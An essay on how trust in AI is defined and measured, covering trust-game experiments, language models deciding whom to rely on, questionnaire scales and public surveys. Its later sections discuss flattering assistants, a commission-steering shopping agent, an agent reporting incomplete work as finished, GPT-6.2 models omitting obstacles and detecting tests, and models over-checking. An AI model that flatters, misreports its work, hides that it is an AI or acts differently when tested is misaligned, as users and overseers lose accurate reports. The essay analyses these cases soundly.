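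Emotions are worth measuring even for someone who cares only about behavior, because they may affect whether people trust again. Schniter and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unreliable robot for longer than an unreliable person, because the robot makes them less angry, and may form weaker partnerships with a reliable robot than with a reliable person. A single round of play cannot show whether this happens. In a coin entrustment game, Wu, Linder and colleagues (2016) found that people cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but grew to trust the robots more completely.

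### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People may trust a machine without being trustworthy toward it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. In its trust game, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was worth two cents, paid on top of a fifty-cent fee.

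The AI agent again cooperated as often as people did. As first players, people trusted another person 74 percent of the time and the AI agent 78 percent of the time. As second players, 79 percent expected a human partner to trust them and 83 percent expected the AI agent to. But when their partner trusted them, 75 percent shared with a person and only 34 percent with the AI agent.

By Coleman's condition, the first player in this game should trust the second if the probability that the second will play fair is above 43 percent. A machine that aimed only to earn points should therefore refuse to trust people who know it is a machine. Similarly, Karpus and colleagues argue that if everyone knows a self-driving car will always give way, other drivers may never let it into traffic.

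Karpus and colleagues suggest that people behave this way because they see no sacrifice to repay when a machine cooperates, since it seems only to pursue the objective someone gave it. They see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice, made after weighing selfish against shared interests. The researchers also tested several other explanations. Wanting to beat the machine isn't enough to explain the behavior. In another game, participants who took advantage of a cooperative partner would have finished ahead of the partner but earned less money themselves, and 80 percent cooperated with the AI agent and 86 percent with a person, a difference that could easily be chance. Treating machines as outsiders doesn't fit either, because people cooperate less with outsiders when they expect less cooperation from them, and participants expected as much cooperation from the AI agent as from a person.

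A simpler explanation is that people take advantage of the AI agent because nobody loses money. In the main experiments, the experimenters told people who faced the agent that their own points would become cash, but didn't mention the agent's points. Someone who took all 100 points may have reasoned that she was gaining sixty cents at no one's expense. In a later version, the experimenters said that the agent's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still took advantage of it. This weakens the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out, since few people worry about costing an unnamed institution a dollar.

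People also felt less guilty about exploiting AI agents. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had reported a similar result. To isolate this reaction, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the second player could do the first a favor with no chance of gaining from it. The first player then chose between splitting the proceeds and taking everything. After a favor from a person, 43 percent split the proceeds, compared with 22 percent after a favor from an AI agent. Those who took everything felt much less guilty when the other player was an AI agent.

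Anger at a robot that keeps the money suggests that people think it owed them something, whereas guilt after cheating a robot would suggest that they think they owed it something. A person could feel anger without guilt and not contradict themselves, just as someone can be angry at a faulty washing machine without thinking they owe it anything.

How people treat an AI agent, and how they feel about exploiting it, can depend on their country as well as on the fact that it is a machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes, and compared them with 604 of the earlier American participants. The Japanese participants cooperated with the AI agent as much as with people and felt much the same about exploiting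 either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit the AI agent too, though perhaps less than the Americans did.

One explanation is cultural, since more people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can have emotions, and Buddhist and animist traditions allow objects to have souls. But surveys find that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. The samples also came from different online labor markets, and the Japanese participants were 45 on average, about ten years older than participants across the American series. The experimenters collected the Japanese data in summer 2021, so neither group had yet talked to ChatGPT.

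### When ChatGPT makes the decision

Newer evidence is less favorable to machines. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 3,552 people. When ChatGPT took over their partner's decision, players became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and they coordinated worse.

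The drop in trust conflicts with the equal sums that Schniter and colleagues found. One difference is that their participants knew the robot would copy people, while someone facing ChatGPT has to judge for herself how it plays. Another is that ChatGPT decided in place of a person, and a player might resent her partner for delegating the choice. The presence of a human beneficiary can't explain the drop alone, because Schniter and colleagues included one and the sums were still equal.

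People's behavior in these games also depends on whether they know an AI system is involved. Petrova reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) that participants in the ChatGPT experiment behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI system was deciding, and often secretly relied on it themselves. Similarly, Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work on repeated games in which an algorithm could bring about cooperation only as long as people took it for a human. This creates an awkward incentive for people to hide that their assistant is an AI system when it deals with others on their behalf. If the traveler's assistant emails a guesthouse owner in Lisbon, it may get better treatment by not saying what it is.

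How the machine plays may matter as much as the label. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people exchanged messages with a language model before playing a series of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. People and the model often cooperated when the experimenters had told the model to care about fairness, rather than to be cooperative or selfish. This may be because people hesitate to cheat a partner that seems to mind unfair treatment, while one that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

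### Language models in the trustor's seat

Other researchers have let language models decide whether to trust. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie and colleagues gave models 53 invented identities, with names, genders and addresses, and had them play the trust game as people with ten dollars to send. The models generally showed trust, according to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025). Since a model could also send money at random, they checked its written reasoning for beliefs, desires and intentions that would explain the amount. *The AI in the Mirror* objects that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted as it did.

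Another possible explanation for human-like sums is that models have learned from the thousands of published trust-game experiments that people send about half. A model can imitate a well-known average more easily than it can imitate how a relationship develops. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports results that are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The models matched people's opening trust in one-shot games. But in repeated games, only Claude in its default mode opened as people did, by sending more than 60 percent, and the models repaid trust quite differently from people.

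Invented identities also make it harder to tell whether a model trusts its partner. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which compares what such characters say with how they play, points out that a first player who knows nothing about the second decides based only on the assigned character. A model may send the same partner different sums when playing a suspicious accountant and a generous nurse. Because the difference comes from the role, it would be odd to conclude that the model trusts the partner more in one case.

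*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) tries to measure what a model expects of a partner separately from how the model itself plays. The model receives examples of behavior in the trust game and makes a judgment, which becomes an example for the next round. After enough rounds, the starting examples no longer matter, and the answers settle on what the model expected before it saw any examples. This measure is closer to Gambetta's definition of trust as a probability than the amount of money sent is. The paper also explores using the model with the most human-like expectations as a stand-in for a large human population. That would be risky for questions about machines, since even Americans and Japanese disagree about how to treat the same AI agent.

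### Can models decide when to rely on a partner?

A model that has to work with others needs to rely on the right partner at the right time, so trying to send the average amount that people send is a strange goal for it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested seven models on 324 invented work situations with imperfect partners. At each of three steps, a model could choose an action such as delegating, checking, helping or doing the job itself. The instructions gave the costs and the rules for how the partner would perform, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost.

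OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 situations. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent of them. Most of these models responded to a partner's success or failure but bought too much protection. In one situation, the cheapest choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner's success and switch to one that rewarded good work after a failure. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted to the evidence but started from too cautious a position, buying the stricter contract after a success and a full guarantee after a failure.

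The models often checked unnecessarily. In 32 situations, the best first move was not to check, but Sonnet checked in 29 and Gemini in 26. More than half of the unnecessary checks across all models could not have reduced later costs, even if checking had been free. In another case, a check cost 0.30 units and was expected to save only 0.046, but every model except Sol paid for it. Han and colleagues modeled trust as checking less often once a partner has behaved well, so by their definition these models trusted too little.

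Some models also failed to use reliance as a way to learn about a partner. Suppose two advisers each recommend a route. In the first round, reserving both routes costs 1.837 units on average, and following one adviser costs 1.860. But following one adviser reveals whether he was right, while reserving both routes reveals only whether at least one of them worked. Over three rounds, starting with one adviser costs 8.681 units and starting with both costs 9.282. In 15 situations where learning this way lowered the total cost, Sol always chose the better first move, Sonnet did so once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Yet in seven matched cases that offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time.

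Telling the models the exact probabilities did not reliably improve their decisions. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore in deciding how to act on a belief, which is the step from trust to reliance in Lee and See's model of automation.

The test measures good reliance better than trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires a trustor to be willing to be vulnerable, but a model that chooses the wrong adviser loses only its score. The published rules also make the model's task easier than the traveler's, so a model that handles these situations perfectly might still fail to check why a hotel keeps appearing at the top of the list.

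A model's decisions about whom to trust affect the people it deals with. According to Chu and Huang, Xie and colleagues found biases related to the partner, and a 2026 article by Lerman and Dover examines how much competence, benevolence, integrity and demographics shape models' trust in humans. Mayer and colleagues identified the first three as reasons for trust. If demographics also affected a model's trust, an assistant managing a guesthouse's bookings might demand a deposit from one guest but not from another with the same record.

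### Who gets the machine's money?

Trust games have payoffs, but a machine has no use for money. Most experimenters leave participants to guess what happens to the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) read the instructions for 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that researchers didn't tell participants where the machine's earnings went in 132 of them. In 14, they told participants that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In only nine did the money go to a person, who was the machine's programmer in two cases.

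They then varied this information in their own experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Each decision maker chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money, one of which was better for her. In some games the partner was passive, and in others the partner had first decided whether to let her choose.

| Who receives the partner's money | How often people chose the less selfish split |
|---|---|
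| A fellow participant, with no machine involved | 30% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| The instructions don't say | 14% |
| The machine | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |

People were therefore much more generous to a machine when the money reached a person through it, though less generous than when they dealt with a person directly. When they were ahead, they would give up about 53 pence to raise another person's earnings by a pound, and about 31 pence if the money went through a machine. If no person stood to gain, they would give up almost nothing and no longer tended to repay a kind move. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the rare gifts that helped nobody and wasted money to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter. The same causes may also explain some of the sharing with AI agents in other experiments.

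People who received no information about the payoffs behaved almost exactly like those who knew that the machine kept the money. When asked afterward, 42 percent of them said that nobody received the money, compared with 18 percent of 150 other people who read the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what made selfishness easier to justify. The players may instead have made up the belief when asked, to excuse what they had already done, in which case it would still be self-serving but wouldn't have caused their selfishness.

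This helps to explain why it matters in some experiments, but not in others, whether a person receives the money an AI system earns. A player deciding how much to give back has to ask whether anyone will benefit, while a player who sends money hoping to get more back can think mainly about her own gain. The first players in the experiment by Schniter and colleagues were sending money in this way, and they sent as much to a robot that earned for nobody as to one that earned for a person.

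### Can a trustee with nothing at stake reciprocate?

A human second player who returns money gives up something she could have kept. The robot that copied human choices returned similar amounts but gave up nothing. The students whose choices it copied had given up real money, but to other people. A language model that is told it has 30 dollars and answers that it will return 15 also gives up nothing, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if being honest meant losing something.

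A game theorist can treat a machine as a player, because backward induction requires only that a player consistently prefer some outcomes to others, and a programmer can make a system choose whatever earns the most points. Most people seem to accept this. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues describe, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 on a scale of 100, while agreement that they can behave as if they desire it, when programmed that way, averaged 65. On the strategic account, such a machine can be tempted and can resist temptation for the sake of later rounds. Someone who thinks reciprocity means giving up something one cares about would call this an imitation. On Jones's later view, the question is instead whether the trustee acts because someone is counting on it, which a trustee could do without giving anything up.

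Outside the laboratory, somebody usually receives the money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their paid versions. Replika, which its maker sells as a caring companion, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided a direct recommendation and said the payment would not benefit it personally, but did not explicitly mention that OpenAI would earn the money. The traveler's assistant could truthfully give the same answer about the hotel commission, which goes to the vendor.

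## Which kind of trust do studies of AI measure?

Trust games record what people do with money, but most researchers who study trust in AI use questionnaires. If they had studied the traveler to Lisbon from the evening she gave her assistant her card details, they could have asked how confident she felt, counted how many of its suggestions she accepted, or asked whether she thought it competent and honest. A journal article might report any of these as her "trust", even though the results might differ.

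| What researchers record | Typical measure | Definition it fits best | Whom it misclassifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attitude | Agreement with "I am confident in the system" | Lee and See's, on which trust is an attitude toward an agent that will help with one's goals | Someone who answers warmly but has nothing at stake |
| A behavior | Share of the system's advice that a person follows | Coleman's, on which placing trust is an action | Someone who follows advice because she has no time to check it |
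| A judgment of trustworthiness | Ratings of competence, benevolence and integrity | The belief half of the best-interest definition | Someone who thinks highly of the system but won't give it her card |

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) use the example of a seriously ill patient to show that trusting a doctor differs from following her advice and from thinking her well qualified. The patient may follow the advice only because he has no other option, or trust it but not follow it because he can't afford the treatment. He may also think the doctor well qualified without trusting her, since he risks nothing by forming that opinion. They therefore recommend the term "trust-related behavioral measures" instead of "behavioral trust".

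Researchers have no standard way to measure trust as the moral account defines it. To find out whether someone has the readiness to feel betrayed that Holton describes, they would have to ask about it before anything went wrong. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* lists two questionnaires from 2026 that come a little closer, one covering attachment and faith and the other reciprocity.

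### How often researchers use each measure

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers about people making decisions with help from AI. Only 22 defined trust, and they used eleven definitions between them. Of the 66 papers with quantitative studies, 56 used questionnaires and 25 recorded behavior. In 24 of the 56, the questionnaire was a single question, such as how much participants had trusted an algorithm's predictions about speed dating. The other 32 used 21 different questionnaires, and 19 of them changed the original without testing whether the new version still worked.

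*Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) found even heavier use of questionnaires. According to Scharowski and colleagues, the paper estimated that 89 percent of publications measure trust in AI this way and only 6 percent measure distrust.

Newer reviews count different things, but self-report is still the most common approach. Of the papers on robots reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5 percent used questions written for the study, 23.5 percent combined several kinds of measure, and 20.6 percent used validated questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on how unsettling, almost-human machines affect trust, found 24 studies that measured trust directly, mainly by self-report, and seven that inferred it from behavior. In five of those seven, participants never interacted with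 the machine. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) covered only questionnaires with several questions and still found widely differing ideas of trust across 45 studies.

Researchers also mix up measuring the trustor with measuring the trustee. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, criticizes the field for confusing measurements of trust, which is a psychological state, with measurements of the properties that would justify it.

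The estimate for distrust is from 2022, and some researchers have since given distrust equal attention. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, uses six categories for trust and seven for distrust. It describes distrust as a distinct phenomenon with its own logic, but six of the distrust categories are opposites of the trust categories, such as "incompetence" for "competence", and the seventh is deception.

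### Twelve statements about a system

Researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In the first five, the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way, arouses suspicion, makes the person wary and will cause harm. In the other seven, the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable, and the person is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

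These statements draw on several definitions at once. "Deceptive" and "integrity" belong with the moral account, and the statement about harm is close to Gambetta's "not detrimental to us". "Reliable" would fit the view that trust is just a favorable estimate of risk. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), whose participants rated a chatbot after tasks that included planning a trip, prints related words beside some of the statements, including "betray" beside "deceptive" and "love" beside "reliable". No statement mentions the user's best interest or the vendor's incentives, so a high average doesn't show which kind of trust a person has.

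Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 (−1 would be perfect). They concluded that the scale measured a single range from distrust to trust. Many researchers therefore reverse the five negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve ratings.

Suppose a newcomer with hardly any opinion of a chatbot answers 2 to every question, which gives her an overall score of 3.7. An experienced user, who relies on the chatbot for some tasks and watches it closely in others, answers 6 to every question and scores 4.3. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, although he has strong reasons both to trust the chatbot and to distrust it, and she has neither.

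### Testing the scale on good and bad AI

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the twelve statements measure one attitude or two when people apply them to AI. They registered their plan and hypotheses in advance, recruited 1,500 people in the United States and kept the answers of 1,485. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and rated the AI after each. Each person saw one of the two perform well and the other badly. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

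They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a proposed number of underlying attitudes could explain how people's answers rise and fall together. The first two measures in the table show how badly a model fits the answers, so lower is better. The third shows how much better the model fits than one in which the answers are unrelated, so higher is better.

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Trust and distrust as separate factors |
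|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model fit much better but still missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin.

Trust and distrust scores both clearly separated good AI from bad. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. For the good and bad cars, trust averaged 4.10 and 2.06, and distrust 2.90 and 4.95. Across all the answers, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation that Jian and colleagues had found. Much of that correlation comes from the videos, which pushed the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation closer to −0.5 among people who watched the same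 video.

People with higher trust scores also tended to report more positive feelings (a correlation of 0.41), while distrust was only weakly correlated with positive feelings (−0.17). Negative feelings were more strongly correlated with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). This fits Luhmann's view that distrust is the more emotional of the two.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may reflect only how the statements are worded. People sometimes misread negative statements or respond to them differently, whatever the topic, and the distrust factor consists of the questionnaire's five negative statements. The researchers answer that theory supports separating trust from distrust in this case. However, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), which favors measuring both, reports that few studies have tested the theory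 and that much of the work on it repeats common-sense assumptions. A better questionnaire would include positively worded signs of distrust, such as "I would check every answer", and negatively worded signs of trust, such as "I would not hesitate to give it my card".

Even a real difference might not require two kinds of attitude. Scharowski and colleagues describe a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but double-checks its scientific references. Jacovi and colleagues would call these two contracts, and a separate question about each would capture the user's attitude. Someone who expects good work on a task but stays alert for trouble on that same task is harder to place on a single scale. The traveler, for example, might expect her assistant to find a decent hotel and still look for signs that somebody paid for the recommendation.

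Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust as separate averages. This makes sense even if the two turn out to be one thing, because readers can combine the separate averages themselves but cannot recover them from a combined one.

### Following advice and accepting code

Researchers have to interpret behavior, even though it seems more objective than a questionnaire. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right, and two people each follow 60 of them. One follows all the right ones. The other chooses at random and follows about 36 right and 24 wrong. If researchers count only how often people follow the system, the two look equally trusting. Vereschak and colleagues found only four papers that broke such counts down in this kind of detail.

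A person may also make the choice an AI recommends because she would have made it anyway. Some researchers therefore ask people for a decision first, then show them the AI's recommendation and count how often those who disagreed switch to it. This isolates the influence of the advice but does not show why they switched.

Research on coding assistants relies heavily on whether programmers accept the code an assistant suggests. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* objects that some papers with coauthors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon treat a high acceptance rate as trust. Among 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering venues from 2022 to 2024, the review found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and one used an established model of it. In information systems, a neighboring field,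 20 of 24 papers used such a model.

The review's main objection is that philosophers and psychologists treat trust as an attitude, while acceptance is a behavior that also depends on time pressure and other circumstances. Many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. They may be relying on something else, such as automated tests, to catch mistakes. The review calls this "trust laundering", because weak trust in the assistant's output is taken for trust once the surrounding process looks safe.

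On Coleman's strategic account, trust is an action, so researchers can measure it by counting actions, but only those in which someone gives up control of something she could lose. A programmer who reads an AI's suggestion, tests it and keeps it has risked little, so a high acceptance rate may show only that the suggestions were good.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) uses a survey and written answers instead of acceptance rates, for similar reasons. It adds that programmers often prefer to get code from a chat window, where it is harder to tell what they accepted than when a suggestion appears in the code itself.

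### Giving participants something to lose

Jacovi and colleagues hold that an experiment can measure trust only if participants depend on the system and a bad result would matter to them. Asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task therefore measures neither their trust nor the system's trustworthiness.

Only two or three of seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations of AI met this condition. The test was whether each task took a person real effort, roughly a few minutes of reading, and whether a mistake would do any harm. One task that qualified was judging from a report of a medical trial whether a treatment had a significant effect.

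The videos in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues don't meet the condition, because the viewers had nothing to lose. They rated the scene with the bad car at 89 for risk on a scale from 0 to 100, but the risk was to a pedestrian in a staged video, and the viewers were paid £1.50 whatever the car did. On Jacovi and colleagues' definition, they judged the car's trustworthiness but were not in a position to trust it. The experiment is still good evidence about what it was meant to test, which is how the questionnaire works.

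A behavioral measure can have the same weakness. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants compared three summaries of the same research paper, one written by a person, one written by a language model and one rewritten by a model. The study treats their preferences as signs of comparative trust. But a participant can prefer a summary because it reads well, and she would have lost nothing by choosing a worse one.

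Stakes are also hard to create at work, because the person who accepts a suggestion may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. According to the review of coding assistants, flaws in generated code surface after a delay and often affect others, such as reviewers, security teams or users. The programmer may have left the company by then. The review also expresses doubt that questionnaires can ever capture the moment when someone makes herself vulnerable, as parents do when they leave their child with a babysitter.

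### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Jacovi and colleagues also ask whether a person's trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring trust again.

Suppose researchers give 200 travelers fifty euros each, which they lose if a booking goes badly wrong. The assistant gets 90 percent of bookings right. After twenty bookings, the travelers' average estimate of the chance that the next one will be correct is 85 percent. For half of them, the researchers then replace the assistant with one that looks the same but is right only 60 percent of the time. After twenty more bookings, the average estimate has fallen to 65 percent in this group and to 80 percent in the group that kept the original assistant.

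| | Real accuracy, before and after | Average estimate, before and after | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered assistant | 90% → 60% | 85% → 65% | −20 points |
| Unaltered assistant | 90% → 90% | 85% → 80% | −5 points |

Trust fell by 15 points more in the group with the altered assistant, so worse performance caused 15 points of that group's fall. Accuracy fell by 30 points, so the average loss of trust due to performance was half the loss of accuracy. The same average could result if half of the travelers lowered their estimates by the full 30 points, while the rest kept trusting the assistant because of its pleasant manner. Researchers would need individual results to find out.

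Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change in trust as a sign of how much of the trust is warranted. But a traveler whose trust dropped from 85 percent to zero after one mistake would show the largest change without being a good judge of the system. It is better to compare the change in trust with the change in the system.

Researchers should also change the property people are supposed to be trusting. If they kept the assistant's accuracy the same but made it favor hotels that pay commissions, most travelers would not notice, and their trust would stay the same. The test would then count their trust in its impartiality as unwarranted, which seems right because that trust did not depend on whether the assistant was impartial.

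Scharowski and colleagues came close to running this test. They varied how well the AI performed, and the ratings changed with it. But each participant saw one good system and a different bad one, so the ratings could differ without anyone's trust in a single system changing. The bad system's errors were also easy to notice, as when a chatbot says the sky is brown.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately exposed people to an AI adviser's errors and recorded both their attitudes and their behavior. In their review, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) report that people's trust ratings fell after the errors, but their reliance on the advice fell by less. Researchers using only the questionnaire would have overestimated how well people had adjusted. Of the six studies reviewed, only this one introduced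 explicit errors, and none formally checked whether people's confidence matched the system's accuracy.

Other studies cover parts of the test. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people without medical training estimated the accuracy of an AI system that detects skin cancer, and the researchers compared their estimates with its measured performance. This checks whether trust is calibrated but not what caused it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a chatbot-testing system that logs what the chatbot does at each step alongside the user's ratings, so researchers can see how trust changes after a particular mistake.

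There is also some evidence that people can trust AI systems with little basis. Aquilino and colleagues describe a study in which participants who received no information about an AI system's performance reported more trust in it than those who did, regardless of how the researchers framed the information. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists came to trust models without good reason.

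### What does a "yes" mean in a public survey?

Surveys of the public often report trust in AI as a single percentage. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* reports that 44 percent of Americans "trust the use of AI in healthcare", down from 52 percent two years earlier, based on a 2026 survey of 1,043 people.

A person could agree with that phrase under any of the four definitions. She might believe that the software will serve her best interest, that her doctor will keep a commitment to use it with care, that the software will do her no harm, or that the hospital fears lawsuits. The phrase fits the non-hostile-conduct account best, because it names no task or system. For many patients it may describe only confidence in Luhmann's sense, since they don't choose their hospital's software.

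The same survey shows how far attitudes and behavior can differ. Among people who already use AI to manage their health, 88 percent said they trust it and the other 12 percent did not. Among people who don't use it, 38 percent said they trust it. Researchers who measured trust by counting users would wrongly include that 12 percent and miss that 38 percent.

The eight-point fall is also hard to interpret. Some of the people who stopped saying they trust AI in healthcare may now suspect that it will harm them, while others may have become unsure. A hospital would need to respond differently to these two groups of patients, but it can't work out the size of each group from a single percentage for trust.

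## Do the definitions contradict one another?

What people mean when they say they trust AI matters only if the definitions lead to different verdicts. Four cases show how often they do:

- A driver uses a navigation app that finds the fastest route 95 times in 100. Its maker charges a flat fee and sells no advertising.
- The traveler to Lisbon asks a writing assistant whether her wedding speech is any good. The speech lasts twenty minutes and includes a story about the groom's former girlfriend. The assistant calls it moving, because its developer trained it on users' ratings and users give high ratings to praise.
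- A man asks a shopping agent for a winter coat. It buys one for €120 from a shop that pays the agent's provider a commission, although an equally good coat costs €100 elsewhere.
- A manager asks a work agent to add up sales in ten regions. The file for one region is missing. The agent adds up the other nine and tells her that the report is finished.

People can trust by mistake, so someone who knew none of these details could trust any of the four systems under any definition. The table therefore shows whether a user who knew how each system behaves could still trust it. The verdicts under the moral account also take in the company behind each system, since most people who hold that account would look to the company for goodwill or a commitment.

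| Case | Best-interest definition | Moral account | Non-hostile-conduct account | Strategic account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | Yes | No, she only relies on it | Yes | Yes, if she counts on the maker's incentives |
| Flattering assistant | No | No | Yes, if bad advice would do little harm | Yes for praise, no for an honest opinion |
| Shopping agent | No | No, unless he agreed to the commission | Yes, if he would have paid as much on his own | Yes, if the time saved is worth more than €20 |
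| Work agent | No | No | Depends on what the missing figures cost her | Yes for gaps she would discover, no for the rest |

### Where the verdicts split

The definitions disagree about whether a driver can trust the navigation app, because only some of them require a particular motive. If she needs the fastest route, she has good reason to believe that the app will serve her interest, and the best-interest definition doesn't require any particular motive for doing so. On the moral account, she only relies on the app, as Kant's neighbors relied on his walk. This doesn't mean that the app is flawed or that she has reason to distrust it. Simion and Kelp would disagree with the moral account, because they think a device can be trustworthy by performing its function well.

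On the strategic account, relying on the app is an excellent bet. If a good route saves her ten minutes and a bad one wastes 20, Coleman's condition requires a two-thirds chance of a good route, and she has a 95 percent chance. But the app has no incentives of its own, though its maker does if drivers would switch to a rival after a few traffic jams.

The flattering assistant has the opposite problem, because its incentives produce the bad behavior. It praises users because they reward praise. The traveler could predict this and still not know whether to cut the story about the girlfriend from her toast. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) explains that when people delegate work to an AI agent that treats approval as success, it checks its work against a model of what its supervisor will accept, so it "has learned the supervisor, not the task". Lumbroso's example is "You look good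 today", which can be a report or flattery, and the sentence doesn't show which. Asking the assistant for its reasons may not help. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The assistant isn't trying to hurt the traveler, and an embarrassing toast is a small harm. If she had asked it about putting her savings into a friend's restaurant, the harm could be large enough to change the non-hostile verdict too.

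The shopping agent case shows the difference between benefiting the user and not harming him. The provider's divided loyalty cost the man €20 compared with the best purchase available. But if he would otherwise have spent an hour in town and paid €130, the agent did him no harm, and he can sensibly keep using it if he values his hour at more than €20. The moral verdict depends on whether the provider told him about the commission and he agreed to it. If so, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed, even though the coat costs the same.

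### The agent that left out the missing file

The work agent has a fault similar to one that OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file, and that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. However, the models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks.

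The summary describes the fault as omitting obstacles, while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The difference between omission and deception matters more under some definitions than others. An omission is enough to fail the best-interest definition, since the manager would want to know that her total covers nine regions. Deception also involves an aim to mislead. In 2018, Andras and colleagues proposed a rule that a machine explaining its actions must not deliberately withhold relevant information to deceive. Counting omissions won't show whether an agent broke this rule, because a careless agent and a deceptive one could leave out the same file. On the moral account, the manager should not trust either agent to report obstacles, but she has reason to resent only the deceptive one.

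On the strategic account, a vendor has little reason to fix gaps that customers never discover, so it matters which gaps come to light. Tests can uncover some of them, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor did. A model that can detect a test might report obstacles more carefully during the test than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores from one model to the next mean that OpenAI is losing ground, but this is a forecast rather than a measurement.

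### What remains once the task is fixed

Some of these disagreements disappear if the user says what she trusts the system to do. Under all four definitions, nobody who knew the facts could trust the flattering assistant to judge a speech honestly, the shopping agent to find the cheapest coat or the work agent to mention every missing file, at least where the agent's omissions would go unnoticed.

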